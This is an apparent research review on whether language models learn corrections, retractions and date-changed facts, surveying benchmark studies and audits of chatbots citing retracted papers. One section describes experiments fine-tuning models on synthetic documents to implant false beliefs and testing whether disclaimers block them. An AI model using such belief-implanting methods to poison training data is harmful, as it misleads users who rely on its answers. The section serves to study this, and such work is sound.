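Facts that were once true provide a clearer test of whether a model can hold two answers, because a question can specify the date. In *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026) collected 8,746 cases from Wikidata in which one person succeeded another between 2010 and 2024 as a head of state, head of government, chief executive, chairperson or head coach. They tested four open-weight models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. All were base models, which have not been fine-tuned for chat, because that fine-tuning makes it harder to tell what a model learned from its corpus.

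They asked who holds the position and compared the probabilities the model gave the old and new names. Then they repeated the question with a date when the new person was in office, such as "As of 2022, who was the CEO?" They counted a case as a conflict if the model favoured the old name without the date and the new name with it. To make sure the model had learned the new name, they kept only cases in which that name was reasonably probable when the question included the date.

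| | Range across the four models |
| --- | --- |
| Cases where the model favoured the old name | 53–54% |
| Cases where the new name was probable enough to keep | 28–66% |
| Conflicts, as a share of the cases kept | 4–10% |
| Conflicts in which adding a date to the prompt restored the new answer | 61–81% |

Llama 3.1 8B had the highest rate of conflict, at 10.3 per cent, and the smallest model had the lowest, at 4.1 per cent. The models also differ in their training data and cutoffs, so this doesn't establish that conflict increases with size. In every model, the rate was highest for heads of state, ranging from 7 to 24 per cent.

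Conflict accounts for only a minority of the outdated answers. For Llama 3.1 8B, 66 per cent of cases were kept, and 10.3 per cent of those showed conflict. That is about 7 per cent of all cases, or roughly one in eight of those in which the model favoured the old name. In the rest of those, either the new name was too improbable to pass the test or adding a date didn't put it ahead. Many of the people involved are probably obscure, and a model that knew nothing about them would favour the old name about half the time by guessing.

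The researchers tested dated prompts on cases they had already selected, in which a date tipped the model towards the newer name, so the prompts were likely to work well. They might work less well on a random sample of outdated answers. Someone also has to suspect that an answer is out of date before trying a dated prompt. Hossain and colleagues trained a classifier to detect conflicts automatically, but it performed little better than chance.

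They did find more direct evidence that the newer name was available inside the model. They recorded the model's internal state while it processed the dated question, then copied one layer's state into the model while it processed the undated question. With the best layer for each model, this changed the answer in 72 to 85 per cent of conflicts.

It's not clear how much of this applies to retracted claims, since the stroke trial's finding was never correct. Asking "As of 2026, does the supplement prevent strokes?" might lead the model to use newer research. But if no later article in the corpus says that the supplement doesn't prevent strokes, the model has no newer answer to recall. Mentioning the retraction in the prompt seems more promising, though a user who already knows about it doesn't need the model's warning.

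### Does a warning on the page help?

A labelled paper contains both the claim and the warning, so a model trained on it might learn to disbelieve the claim. Slocum and colleagues tested this by adding disclaimers to their false documents before fine-tuning a model on them.

The shorter disclaimer was a sentence at the top of every document. It explained that somebody had written the text to make language models believe something false. The longer one also summarised the false story and pointed out which parts of it were untrue. The claims ranged from the merely plausible to the absurd:

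- False news that predates the model's cutoff, such as that the golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV Golf league in 2022.
- Technical claims that sound reasonable, such as that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air.
- Egregious claims that contradict basic knowledge, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law.

Both disclaimers weakened belief in the egregious claims but had little or no effect on the more plausible ones. Making the warnings more conspicuous didn't help, even in a version that labeled the document a fake from "Makebelievistan". Putting a warning in synthetic conversations between a user and an assistant had much the same result.

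The models could understand the disclaimers. When the researchers showed a model one of these documents and asked whether it was trustworthy, the model easily recognised that it wasn't. Gracia similarly found that models made good use of labels on versions of EU law in the prompt. Understanding a label in a prompt and taking account of it during training are apparently separate abilities.

The training objective suggests a reason. A disclaimer changes the words that come before the false claim, but the model still has to predict the claim itself. It could learn that the claim follows such disclaimers and is otherwise false, or it could learn the claim as generally true. Both predict the labelled documents equally well, and if no other text contradicts the claim, little in training favours the first. The model has already learned a great deal about gravity that conflicts with the inverse cube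 law, and treating the claim as something that only follows disclaimers lets it fit both the labelled documents and the rest of its training data. It has learned nothing comparable about methane in Roman concrete. Slocum and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but it would account for the difference between plausible and egregious claims.

One variation did work, which was to train the model on conversations that began with an instruction to treat a set of false facts as true. When the researchers removed the instruction, the model no longer accepted the facts. They suggest that it learned the false answers as part of a role, separate from how it normally answers. Adding the same instruction to ordinary documents was less effective, although it kept the model from believing the egregious claims. A retraction banner is much more like the disclaimers than like this instruction.

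#### How this compares with a retraction banner

The experiments differ from a retraction in several ways, and the differences don't all point in the same direction.

| | Disclaimer experiments | A retracted paper on the web |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Text that states the claim | About 40,000 documents | A few copies and some citing papers |
| Share of that text with a warning | All of it | Often a minority |
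| What the warning states | The content is false | The journal has withdrawn the paper |
| Stage of training | Fine-tuning of a finished model | Pretraining |

A banner may work less well than the disclaimers because it is less explicit and often leaves open whether the finding is false. Even if a model used the banner perfectly, the unmarked copies and the later papers that cite the finding without comment would give it no sign that the finding had been flagged.

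A model could also do better in ordinary pretraining than in the disclaimer experiments. Those experiments used 20 million tokens about a single claim, far more than even a famous retracted paper is likely to produce, and a warning might have more effect when the claim is repeated less often. Pretraining data also includes thousands of retracted papers with similar labels, along with many articles about what retraction means. The model may learn from these to treat such papers differently, much as GPT-3 learned to follow the more reliable outlet. In the disclaimer experiments, the warning was new to the model and applied to only one claim.

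Most importantly, fine-tuning a finished model on synthetic documents differs from pretraining it on the web. The disclaimer results are good evidence that a warning doesn't automatically stop a model from learning a claim as true, but they don't measure how much a retraction banner reduces belief. Measuring that would require comparing two models whose pretraining data differ only in the banners.

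### Why do models reject famous myths?

Language models learn the correction in some cases. Most current chatbots correctly answer that vaccines don't cause autism and that the Earth isn't flat, although many web pages claim otherwise. This suggests that repetition isn't the only thing that affects what a model learns.

Older models did less well. On TruthfulQA, a 2022 test of common misconceptions that Krestnikov cites, models repeated falsehoods popular among humans. Developers have since done much more to make their models accurate, and well-known myths are obvious to check, so some of the improvement probably comes from training after pretraining rather than from the corpus. No study seems to have separated the two by following famous myths through pretraining.

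The corpus probably accounts for some of it, though, because famous myths attract a great many corrections. By the frequency rule, a myth that appears in 1,000 documents and is denied 9,000 times in similar contexts has a probability of only 10 per cent. Unusually for a retracted paper, most later citations of Wakefield's paper on vaccines and autism mention the retraction. News stories and health websites have also repeatedly rejected its claim.

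These corrections are also more useful to a model than a retraction notice. A public health page might include the question "Do vaccines cause autism?", worded much as a user would type it, followed by the answer "No". A notice about Wakefield's article mainly repeats its title, which concerns bowel disease and developmental disorder in children and doesn't mention vaccines. Someone who asks about vaccines may never use words that lead the model to recall the notice.

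The variety and timing of corrections also matter. Thousands of debunking articles, spread through the training data, reinforce the correction before the model forgets it. They also explain why the claim is wrong, citing large studies of children with and without the vaccine, which connects the correction to other facts the model has learned and makes the claim less probable to it. Slocum and colleagues found that the less probable a false claim was to a model beforehand, the harder it was to implant, and that disclaimers worked on claims that contradict well-established knowledge. A warning on a copy of Wakefield's paper may therefore work largely because so much other text already supports the warning.

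The invented stroke trial has none of these advantages. It is plausible, few people have heard of it, and its notice may appear only a few times in the corpus. But an obscure claim needs fewer corrections than a famous one. If deduplication leaves three copies of the trial, four articles that contradict its finding in similar words would bring the false version down to 43 per cent under the frequency rule. A journal could supply one of these four by stating in its notice that the data were invented and that there is no good evidence the supplement prevents strokes.

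## Do deployed models know which papers have been retracted?

Deployed models without web access seldom know which papers have been retracted. In the most direct test so far, three such models each recognised fewer than one in five of 161 well-known retracted papers as retracted. Chatbots with web search can do better, but in a 2025 test of nine free tools, the best handled only 8 of 15 retracted papers correctly.

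The offline tests come first, since only they isolate what a model learned in training.

### Rating papers and checking claims from memory

In *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?*, Thelwall, Lehtisaari and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, to rate the quality of 217 papers from their titles and abstracts. From 56,705 papers that Scopus or Retraction Watch listed as retracted or questionable, they chose the ones with the most attention from news media, Wikipedia and social media, because a model should be most likely to have learned about those retractions. The model had no web access and rated each paper 30 times on the four-star scale that the UK uses to assess university research.

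None of the 6,510 reports mentioned a retraction or a relevant error. Almost three quarters of the papers had an average rating between three stars ("internationally excellent") and four ("world leading"). Another 27 papers averaged below 2.5 stars, which might mean that the model had learned something about their reputation. But the reports gave reasons unrelated to the retractions, such as a lack of novelty. The closest they came to mentioning the problems was in five cases where they called the topic controversial. The model's cutoff of October 2023 explains very little of this, because only eight of the 217 papers drew their first serious criticism after that date.

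But some of the high ratings may have been fair. Only about 70 per cent of the papers had simply been retracted or withdrawn. Journals had retracted and republished another 26, and most of the rest had a correction, an expression of concern, or only criticism on other sites. The task also never mentioned retraction, so a model might not have mentioned one even if it had learned of it.

The researchers also accidentally submitted two papers with a retraction notice in place of the abstract. These averaged 1.01 and 1.13 stars. The model apparently makes some use of a notice in the prompt, although a notice contains no research and would deserve a low rating anyway.

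In a second experiment, closer to what an ordinary user might do, Thelwall and colleagues extracted 61 claims from the retracted papers, such as "Green coffee extract reduces obesity", and asked the same model ten times about each one whether it was true. They left out papers that journals had retracted only for duplicate publication or ethical violations.

| GPT-4o mini's answer about the claim | Share of 610 answers |
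| --- | --- |
| True, generally true or likely to be true | 43.8% |
| Consistent with research | 9.5% |
| Partly true, or true in some contexts | 13.0% |
| Controversial or uncertain | 11.0% |
| Not established or not supported by research | 21.6% |
| False | 1.1% |

The model agreed at least partly with the claims two thirds of the time, and it said 12 of them were true all ten times. One claim in the set was that *Acinonyx kurteni* is the earliest known species of cheetah. That name is based on a single fossil, which is a forgery, and the journal retracted the paper in 2012, more than a decade before the model's cutoff.

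The model always expressed doubt about five claims. All five were about health or medicine, and three concerned Covid-19 (ivermectin, face masks and vaccination). This fits the idea that models learn only the corrections of famous myths, but OpenAI may also have trained the model to be careful about these topics.

The experiment's main weakness is that it has no comparison group. Most claims in abstracts sound reasonable, and a model that was never trained on the paper may agree with them anyway. One of the 61 claims was that lawns left unmown in May have more pollinators, which most people would probably accept without reading a study. To find out how much the retracted papers contributed to the models' agreement, the researchers would have needed to test similar claims from unretracted papers, or the same claims reversed.

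*Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* provides another example. It tested 141 claims from 91 papers that journals retracted after 2024, too late for the notices to reach the models' training data. Before any attempt to remove the claims, Olmo 3 7B's answers exactly matched the papers' on 85 to 88 per cent of the questions, and Llama 3 8B's did on 76 to 85 per cent. These figures don't measure how often models retain retracted claims, because the researchers used Olmo to select the questions and discarded claims it couldn't answer reliably. Many questions were also true/false or multiple choice, so a model could give the paper's answer without having learned the claim.

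Gracia ran a better-controlled test of this kind on EU law, where there is an official answer to check against. He wrote 59 questions whose answers differ between the text as first published and the corrected text, and put them to five models with 7 to 235 billion parameters, without giving them any documents to consult. Of the 295 answers, 57 per cent gave neither version. Of the rest, 45 per cent gave the erroneous version, which is about what chance would produce. The share of erroneous answers in this group showed no clear trend with model size. Only one of the 295 answers was an admission of not knowing.

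These errors were present from the day of publication, like those in the invented stroke trial, though few people ever discussed them. The result doesn't establish that the models learned the errors from old copies. Gracia also compared a model trained on a large collection of legal texts with the general model it was built from, expecting the legal model to favour the erroneous wording more often, but it didn't.

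### Asking for a paper's status

Mike Thelwall's follow-up study, *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, tested this directly on the 161 papers from the earlier set that journals had retracted before October 2023, at least nine months before the cutoffs he found for the three models. He gave each model each paper's title and abstract and asked whether the paper had been retracted, why, and what the notice said.

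GPT OSS 120B recognised 29 of the papers (18 per cent), Gemma 3 27B recognised 25 (16 per cent) and DeepSeek R1 70B recognised 19 (12 per cent). All three are open-weight models, which he ran offline. These retractions are among the most publicised, so the rate for an ordinary retracted paper is probably lower.

Even correct answers usually included wrong details. The models often named the wrong journal and almost always gave the wrong volume number. Gemma gave data fabrication as one reason for the retraction of a famous paper on near-room-temperature superconductivity. That was in the right general area, but the retraction notice stated that the paper misreported where the materials came from and how the researchers had measured and processed the data, and that others had questioned the electrical resistance data.

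#### Why the overlap suggests training data

The three models mostly recognised the same papers. If their answers had been unrelated, the expected number of papers that all three called retracted would have been

$$161 \times \frac{29}{161} \times \frac{25}{161} \times \frac{19}{161} \approx 0.5.$$

The actual number was 14.

| Models that called the paper retracted | Papers observed | Papers expected if answers were unrelated |
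| --- | --- | --- |
| All three | 14 | 0.5 |
| Two | 9 | 9.3 |
| One | 13 | 52.9 |
| None | 125 | 98.3 |

The three models come from different companies, and none of them could look anything up. They most likely agree because their training data overlap and a few retractions were so widely reported that all three learned about them.

Another possibility is that all three reacted to something in the abstracts. A model could guess that a paper claiming a miracle cure for Covid had been retracted, without having learned anything about that paper. Thelwall's check on valid papers makes random guessing unlikely. He put the same question to the models about 34,070 unretracted articles from eight journals of the publisher MDPI. With only the title and abstract, they wrongly called an article retracted 28 times, against 48,803 correct answers. With the full text there were 55 false alarms against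 48,977 correct answers. (In nearly 47,000 further full-text cases, the model gave no answer or one in an unusable format.)

But these were mostly ordinary articles on subjects such as agronomy and electronics, so a model that flags every sensational claim would also have passed this check. A better comparison would use equally famous and controversial papers that have not been retracted.

The models don't seem to be detecting bad research either. When Thelwall asked whether the same MDPI articles contained "clear errors", the models answered yes for between 58 and almost 100 per cent of them, depending on the model and journal. If they based their answers about retraction on errors they had detected, they would have wrongly identified far more articles as retracted.

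#### Did the prompt bring out what the models had learned?

The figures of 12 to 18 per cent may be too low. The prompt told the models to answer "from its title and abstract", and they may have taken this literally and looked for a label. When they answered no, they often explained that the text gave no sign of a retraction. Three of the MDPI articles turned out to be retracted, with "RETRACTED:" at the start of their titles, and eight of nine answers about them based on the full text were correct.

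A title and an abstract may also be poor cues. A news story about a retraction is more likely to name the lead researcher, the university and the journal than to quote the abstract, and the prompt left out all three names. A model might recognise "Wakefield's *Lancet* paper" but fail to connect its retraction to "ileal-lymphoid-nodular hyperplasia", the first words of the paper's title. Thelwall also considers it possible that models store information about retractions in a way that titles and abstracts rarely bring out. Asking about the same papers in several ways, with the researchers' names in some versions, would show how much of the failure is due to the choice of cues.

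### A paper's status and the truth of its finding

A model can be unaware of a retraction and still answer correctly about the finding, or know of the retraction and still repeat the finding. GPT-4o mini's answers about claims therefore don't show whether it had learned of the retractions. Nobody seems to have asked the same model both whether a set of papers had been retracted and whether their findings are true. That would show how often a model recognises a retraction but repeats the finding anyway.

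A retracted finding may also be true. Thelwall and colleagues point out that a study with an ethical violation may still have sound data. One of the most cited retracted papers is a 2013 trial of the Mediterranean diet and heart disease. Its journal replaced it in 2018 with a reanalysis that reached much the same conclusion. A model that recommends the diet isn't repeating a falsehood, although it should cite the newer version.

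An audit that asks whether a paper has been retracted therefore measures knowledge of the scientific record, while one that asks about the paper's findings comes closer to measuring the harm. Many tests of search tools combine the two. Chauhan (2026), in *Dead Science Walking*, proposes counting neutral mentions of a retracted paper's history separately from cases where an AI system uses the paper as support without a warning. An article on vaccine scares, for example, would have to mention Wakefield's paper.

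### Chatbots that may or may not have searched

In several studies of commercial chatbots, it isn't clear whether the chatbot could search the web, so their results are weaker evidence about the effects of training than those of the offline tests.

The study that tested the most chatbots concerns Joachim Boldt, a German researcher with more retractions than anyone else on Retraction Watch's list. Konradin Metze and colleagues gave 21 chatbots a list of 132 publications and asked which had been retracted, according to Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study*. The list contained Boldt's 50 most cited retracted papers, his 50 most cited unretracted ones, and 32 by other people named J. Boldt. The study appeared in the *Journal of Clinical Anesthesia* in October 2025.

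On average, the chatbots found fewer than half of the retracted papers. They also wrongly flagged almost 18 per cent of Boldt's valid papers and about 4.5 per cent of the other researchers' papers. At those rates, even a chatbot that found 25 of the 50 retracted papers would also have flagged about ten valid ones, so more than a quarter of its warnings would have been wrong.

The difference between the two false-alarm rates suggests that the chatbots had partly learned to associate Boldt with retraction, but not which of his papers had been retracted. This supports the suspicion that some of the correct answers in Thelwall's study were guesses based on a topic's reputation. False-alarm rates from ordinary papers also look too optimistic, because someone checking a reference list is most likely to have doubts about authors like Boldt, for whom these chatbots did badly.

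Three months later, Metze and colleagues retested seven of the chatbots with both the original prompt and a shorter one. In April the chatbots had answered either "retracted" or "not retracted", but in July some hedged, for instance by describing papers as "worth double-checking". Metze considers such answers useless in practice. They might accurately reflect what the chatbots had learned, but they are little help to someone who still has to check every paper.

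MIT Technology Review's *AI models are using material from retracted scientific papers* (2025) describes a smaller study in which Weikuan Gu and his team asked ChatGPT (GPT-4o) questions based on 21 retracted medical imaging papers. Its answers referred to retracted papers in five cases and advised caution in three. With so few cases, the study is mainly evidence that the problem occurs.

Gu's group then tested three chatbots on 93 retracted stem cell papers (Yao, Gu and colleagues, 2025, *AI misuse of retracted literature*). They turned each paper's conclusion into a question of the form "Which study concludes that...?"

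| Chatbot | Answers based on a retracted paper | Answers that noted the retraction | Answers with an invented reference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT-4o | 74 of 93 | 46 | 5 |
| Grok 3 | 69 of 93 | 32 | 15 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1 of 93 | 0 | 82 |

DeepSeek's zero has little to do with retractions, because it almost always invented a paper instead of finding the right one. ChatGPT sometimes linked to the articles, which suggests it was searching. The researchers had selected the papers by searching PubMed for titles containing "retracted" or "retraction", so each paper had at least one easily available record with a label in its title. If ChatGPT was searching, its record is unimpressive, because it still left out the retraction in more than a third of the answers that used a retracted paper. None of the three chatbots wrongly described any of 20 valid papers from the same journals as retracted.

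### Tools that search the literature

In June 2025, MIT Technology Review used Gu's 21 papers to test four AI tools advertised for research. Consensus cited 18 of the retracted papers, Ai2 ScholarQA 17, Perplexity 11 and Elicit 5, all without mentioning the retractions. Consensus then added retraction data from publishers, Retraction Watch and other sources, and cited only five of the papers when the magazine repeated the test in August.

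That improvement required only better data for the search engine, not a new model. Much of that data already exists. Elicit told the magazine that it removes papers the OpenAlex index marks as retracted, and Gracia found that OpenAlex had marked 392 of the 397 retracted papers in his random sample. Elicit nevertheless cited five retracted papers, so this kind of filter isn't complete.

A more systematic comparison, *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature* (Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues, 2026), tested nine free tools between June and September 2025. It used 15 retracted papers, the ten most cited ever and five of the most recent as of May 2025. For each paper, the researchers asked for an overview of the topic, a list of relevant articles and a summary of the paper, and asked whether it had been retracted and why.

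| Tool | All five answers correct | Retracted paper included in topic overviews without a warning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT 5 | 8 of 15 | 3 of 15 |
| Claude | 7 | 6 |
| ChatGPT 4 | 6 | 3 |
| Gemini | 6 | 3 |
| Perplexity | 5 | 6 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 4 | 2 |
| SciSpace | 0 | 8 |
| ScienceOS | 0 | 6 |
| Consensus | 0 | 6 |

The last three are research tools, and none of them got all five answers right for any paper. Labenbacher and colleagues suggest these tools search databases that don't regularly add new retractions. They tested the July version of Consensus, so its score of zero may predate the improvement that MIT Technology Review found in August.

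The scoring was strict. A tool got no credit for a paper if any of its five answers was wrong, and an answer that called a paper "heavily criticized" without stating that it had been retracted counted as wrong. Topic overviews were scored too leniently, because a tool could do well by failing to find the paper. The researchers later checked this with unretracted papers, and the tools found the right one in up to 90 per cent of cases, but these were newer versions of the tools. The last question ("Why is [the paper] retracted?") also revealed the answer to the previous question, though only after the tool had answered it.

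Every tool changed at least some of its answers when the researchers repeated a question. The share that changed enough to affect the score ranged from 3 per cent for ChatGPT 4 to 25 per cent for Consensus. With 15 papers and this much variation, the difference between eight correct and six isn't meaningful, but the gap between the general chatbots and the research tools probably is. (The same paper cites Gu's study as finding unacknowledged retracted research in over 70 per cent of prompts, which is hard to square with the five cases out of 21 that MIT Technology Review reported.)

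#### How much publicity a retraction needs

The most encouraging results come from tools that search the open web for several minutes and then write a report. In *How should academic retrieval augmented generation (RAG) systems handle retracted works? (II)*, Aaron Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, compared these with academic search tools on just two retracted papers from 2020. The first, about mentoring of young scientists, had caused a public controversy. The second had one post on Retraction Watch, one short comment on the review site PubPeer, and no mention of the retraction in other journal articles. Tay says the Deep Research modes of OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini reported both retractions, relying on the Retraction Watch post for the second.

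Ai2's tool reported the famous retraction but missed the little-known one. Tay thinks it had relied on other articles that discussed the first paper's problems. That method would miss most cases, because citing papers rarely mention a retraction. Another tool, Undermind, missed the famous retraction but caught the little-known one, apparently because its own record of the second paper had "RETRACTED" in the title. Scopus AI left the famous paper out altogether.

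Two papers are too few for a ranking, but they illustrate that a search tool's success can depend on one database label or one blog post. The audits are also getting old. The newest commercial chatbot they tested is GPT-5, from August 2025, and nobody seems to have published a comparable test of the leading models of late 2026 with search on. Those models would probably do better when asked about a named paper, but it's harder to guess whether they check for retractions when a user asks about strokes without naming a paper.

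Tay also uploaded the quiet paper as a PDF and asked for a summary. ChatGPT (with the o3 model), Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google's NotebookLM and three academic tools all summarised it without warning that it had been retracted. He then uploaded the publisher's marked version, with "RETRACTED" in large letters across the page, and the summaries still didn't mention the retraction. He found that NotebookLM, at least, tended to miss the stamp unless he specifically asked whether the paper had been retracted.

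## Do falsehoods fade from one model to the next?

Nobody seems to have properly measured whether a falsehood becomes less common in newer models after it is corrected. Two famous errors, a nonsense phrase about microscopes and an invented eye disease, are weaker evidence of persistence than they appear, because most known tests of them predate any public correction. The most careful comparison of successive models is about Vietnamese provinces, and it tests for answers that were once true rather than ones that were always false.

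### What a measurement of decay needs

Suppose an older model asserts that the supplement prevents strokes and a newer one doesn't. The retraction may have reached the newer model's training data. But the newer model may also be more cautious about medical claims in general, or it may have found the notice in a web search. To separate these explanations, a tester needs:

- a correction with a known date, and models whose effective cutoffs fall before and after it
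- the same questions and settings for every model
- no web search
- control claims that nobody has corrected.

The controls show how much the models would have changed anyway. If $F$ is the share of corrected falsehoods that a model asserts, and $C$ is the share of control claims it asserts, the decay due to the corrections is

$$(F_{\text{old}} - F_{\text{new}}) - (C_{\text{old}} - C_{\text{new}}).$$

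For example, agreement with the corrected falsehoods might drop from 60 to 40 per cent between two models, while agreement with the controls drops from 62 to 47 per cent. The corrections would then account for only 5 points of the 20-point drop.

Ideally the controls are false too. If they were true, a newer model that was better at science would reject more of the corrected claims than of the controls, even if it had learned nothing from the corrections. Uncorrected false claims are hard to find, because somebody has to know that they are false. One solution is to take them from papers that journals retracted only after both models' training data ended, such as the 91 papers behind the claims in *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?*.

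Existing studies meet some of these conditions. Thelwall's *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* tested models without web search and included a large group of unretracted articles, but it compared models from three companies rather than successive versions of one model.

### Vegetative electron microscopy

Vegetative electron microscopy doesn't exist, though scanning electron microscopy is a common way to photograph very small things. *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers* (Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri, 2025) traces the nonexistent term to two unrelated errors.

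The first was a scanning error. Digitising two 1950s papers from the journal *Bacteriological Reviews* joined "vegetative" in one column to "electron" in the next. The second was probably a translation error. The Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by one dot, and two Iranian papers, from 2017 and 2019, used the phrase in their English captions and abstracts.

According to Freethink's *AI thinks "vegetative electron microscopy" is real*, a Russian chemist noticed the phrase in a 2022 paper, since retracted, and told Alexander Magazinov, a software engineer who looks for fraud in scientific papers. Magazinov found the scanning error and suggested that language models had learned the phrase from the digitised text and were passing it on to researchers who used them for writing.

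Snoswell and colleagues tested part of this idea by giving several models snippets of the 1950s papers and checking whether the models continued with the nonsense phrase or something sensible. Two older models, GPT-2 and BERT, didn't produce the phrase, but GPT-3, from 2020, consistently did. For a version of its successor, GPT-3.5, the 17 most probable completions all contained the phrase, and they were 2.2 times as probable as the next alternative. The researchers also found the error in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 but reported no rates for them.

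They published these results in April 2025. They compared what developers had disclosed about their training data and concluded that the most likely source was Common Crawl, which OpenAI had named as part of GPT-3's training data. This inference is reasonable, but GPT-3 also had about a hundred times as many parameters as GPT-2 and could memorise many more rare passages. BERT also differs from GPT-3 because it fills gaps in a text instead of continuing it. The older models' failure to produce the phrase therefore doesn't prove that it was missing from their training data.

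The tests suggest that an error can last through several generations of models, from 2020 to 2024, but they don't measure how well it survives a correction. The phrase drew wide attention only in early 2025, after the release of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, so those models had little chance to learn that it was nonsense. The publishers' later actions, including a contested retraction at Springer Nature and a correction at Elsevier, dealt with recent papers that used the phrase, not with the scans.

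The tests also measured persistence only in its weakest sense. A model that continues a garbled scan with the same garbled words has memorized the scan, but it might still tell a user who asked that no such technique exists. Direct questions would be particularly important in a retest, because newer training corpora probably contain many articles about the error, all of which repeat the phrase. A newer model could therefore reproduce the phrase more readily than GPT-3 did, yet correctly answer that it is meaningless.

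### Bixonimania

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented a disease called bixonimania to show her students how information gets into language models. It supposedly turns the eyelids pink and comes from the blue light of screens. *Nature* reported on the experiment in April 2026, and Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* retells much of that report.

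| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| Early 2024 | The team puts two posts about the disease on the blogging site Medium |
| April 2024 | Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini and ChatGPT treat the disease as real |
| 26 April 2024 | The server Preprints.org posts the first fake paper |
| 6 May 2024 | Preprints.org posts the second |
| 27 November 2024 | The journal *Cureus* publishes an article that cites the second paper |
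| March 2026 | ChatGPT calls the disease probably made up, then treats it as real a few days later |
| 30 March 2026 | *Cureus* retracts the article |
| 10 April 2026 | Preprints.org withdraws the second fake paper |

The fake papers contained many hints that they were fake, and at least one stated outright that it was made up. Their lead author, Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, whose name translates roughly as "lying loser", worked at a university that doesn't exist. In the Scientific American interview *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström lists other hints, including thanks to colleagues on the Starship Enterprise and funding from the Sideshow Bob Foundation.

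A chatbot that read only the top of the page may have missed these warnings. The abstract of the first paper, *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* (2024), opens like that of an ordinary study, with a description of the disease and an estimate that it affects about one person in 90,000.

#### Search or training?

The earliest chatbot answers about the disease, from April 2024, almost certainly came from web search rather than training data. The first preprint went online on 26 April, so a chatbot that mentioned the disease that month had found either the blog posts or a preprint that was at most four days old, and developers need months to train and release a model. Osmanovic Thunström presents the experiment mainly as a lesson about training data, and she started from the fact that developers train models on Common Crawl. But she also says that the blogs were "picked up" immediately,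 and she mentions that chatbots take in real-time information.

Her other observations are consistent with search. When she gave ChatGPT or a similar system only her symptoms, it began with common conditions such as conjunctivitis and allergies. It suggested bixonimania only after she had ruled these out and mentioned screens and blue light, words that would lead a search engine to the fake papers. She noticed that models described the disease more seriously once a peer-reviewed journal had mentioned it.

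That journal article, *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2024), was a study of 250 patients with dark circles around their eyes. One sentence describes bixonimania as "an emerging form" of the condition, linked to blue light, and cites the second fake preprint. The rest of the article is unrelated to bixonimania. A developer who removed only the two preprints from a corpus would have left this sentence in.

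The answers from 2026 are harder to explain, because nearly two years had passed and newer models could have learned the name in training. Tangermann's *Researchers Invented a Fake Disease to Trick AI* reports that ChatGPT told *Nature* in March that bixonimania was probably "a made-up, fringe, or pseudoscientific label", then contradicted itself a few days later. Different search results, different wordings or chance could have caused the change. Because ChatGPT had web access, these two answers can't show what the underlying model learned.

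#### What the corrections contain

All these tests also came before the corrections. The journal retracted the *Cureus* article after 488 days online, and the server withdrew the second preprint after 704. Until then, the only warnings were the jokes and admissions in the papers.

Of the two official notices, the one from Preprints.org is more useful to a model. In *Retraction* (2026), *Cureus* gives the reason as "three irrelevant references, including one reference to a fictitious disease". Neither the notice nor the title of the retracted article names the disease, so a model trained on the notice would learn nothing about bixonimania. (The notice adds that the researchers disagree with the retraction.) The Preprints.org page for the second fake paper, *Bixonimania* (2024), now has "Withdrawn" before the title and a statement that the content is fabricated.

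News coverage and a Wikipedia article have since explained the hoax in plain language. If chatbots with web search now recognise it, they may just be finding these pages. Unmarked copies of the *Cureus* article and of the first preprint's page still exist.

The word used in the experiment is still well suited to measuring decay, because the team coined it in 2024. Researchers could ask open-weight models about it offline and compare the answers with each model's effective cutoff.

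| Effective cutoff | What the web contained about bixonimania |
| --- | --- |
| Before 2024 | Nothing |
| From mid-2024 to early 2026 | The fake papers, the blog posts and, from November 2024, the *Cureus* article |
| After April 2026 | Many explanations of the hoax, along with the remaining old copies |

Models in the first group would show how often a model invents a plausible answer about an unfamiliar disease, and other made-up disease names could serve as controls throughout. But bixonimania is now much more famous than a typical retracted finding, so if newer models reject it, they will do so for much the same reason they reject the claim that vaccines cause autism.

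### A dated change with controls

*ViAdminShift* (Phan and Nguyen, 2026) comes closest to meeting the conditions for measuring decay, though it concerns facts that became outdated rather than a falsehood. It tests how well models learn a change that makes thousands of old answers wrong on the same day. On 1 July 2025, Vietnam reduced its provinces from 63 to 34, abolished all 696 districts and replaced 10,035 wards, its smallest units, with 3,321.

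Phan and Nguyen tested 67 models. In the main questions, they gave the name of an old ward and asked which province it was in. Each question came in three versions: one with no hint, one that began with "as of" and a date after the reform, and one that named the reform. They took the correct answers from official tables and used wards whose province hadn't changed as controls.

They counted a model as having learned about the reform if it gave only the new province for at least half of the changed wards when the question named the reform. At least 20 of the 67 models passed. But without a hint, 14 of those 20 gave only the new province for no more than 11 per cent of the changed wards. Adding a date often brought out the new answer, and in some models it always did.

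Hossain and colleagues had already found that some base models favour an old office-holder although they have learned the new one. ViAdminShift found the same tendency in deployed models' written answers, and much more strongly. It also allows a comparison across 13 releases of Claude, Anthropic's model family:

| Claude releases | Share of changed wards for which the model gave only the new province |
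| --- | --- |
| The four oldest | At most 5%, with or without hints |
| Seven of the nine later ones | At most 10% without a hint, far more when the question named the reform |
| Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 | 51–52% without a hint |

Models seem to have taken up the newer information in stages. The oldest models lacked information about the reform, the next ones had it but rarely used it unprompted, and two of the latest used it about half the time. A correction might likewise reach models' parameters one or more generations before it changes their ordinary answers.

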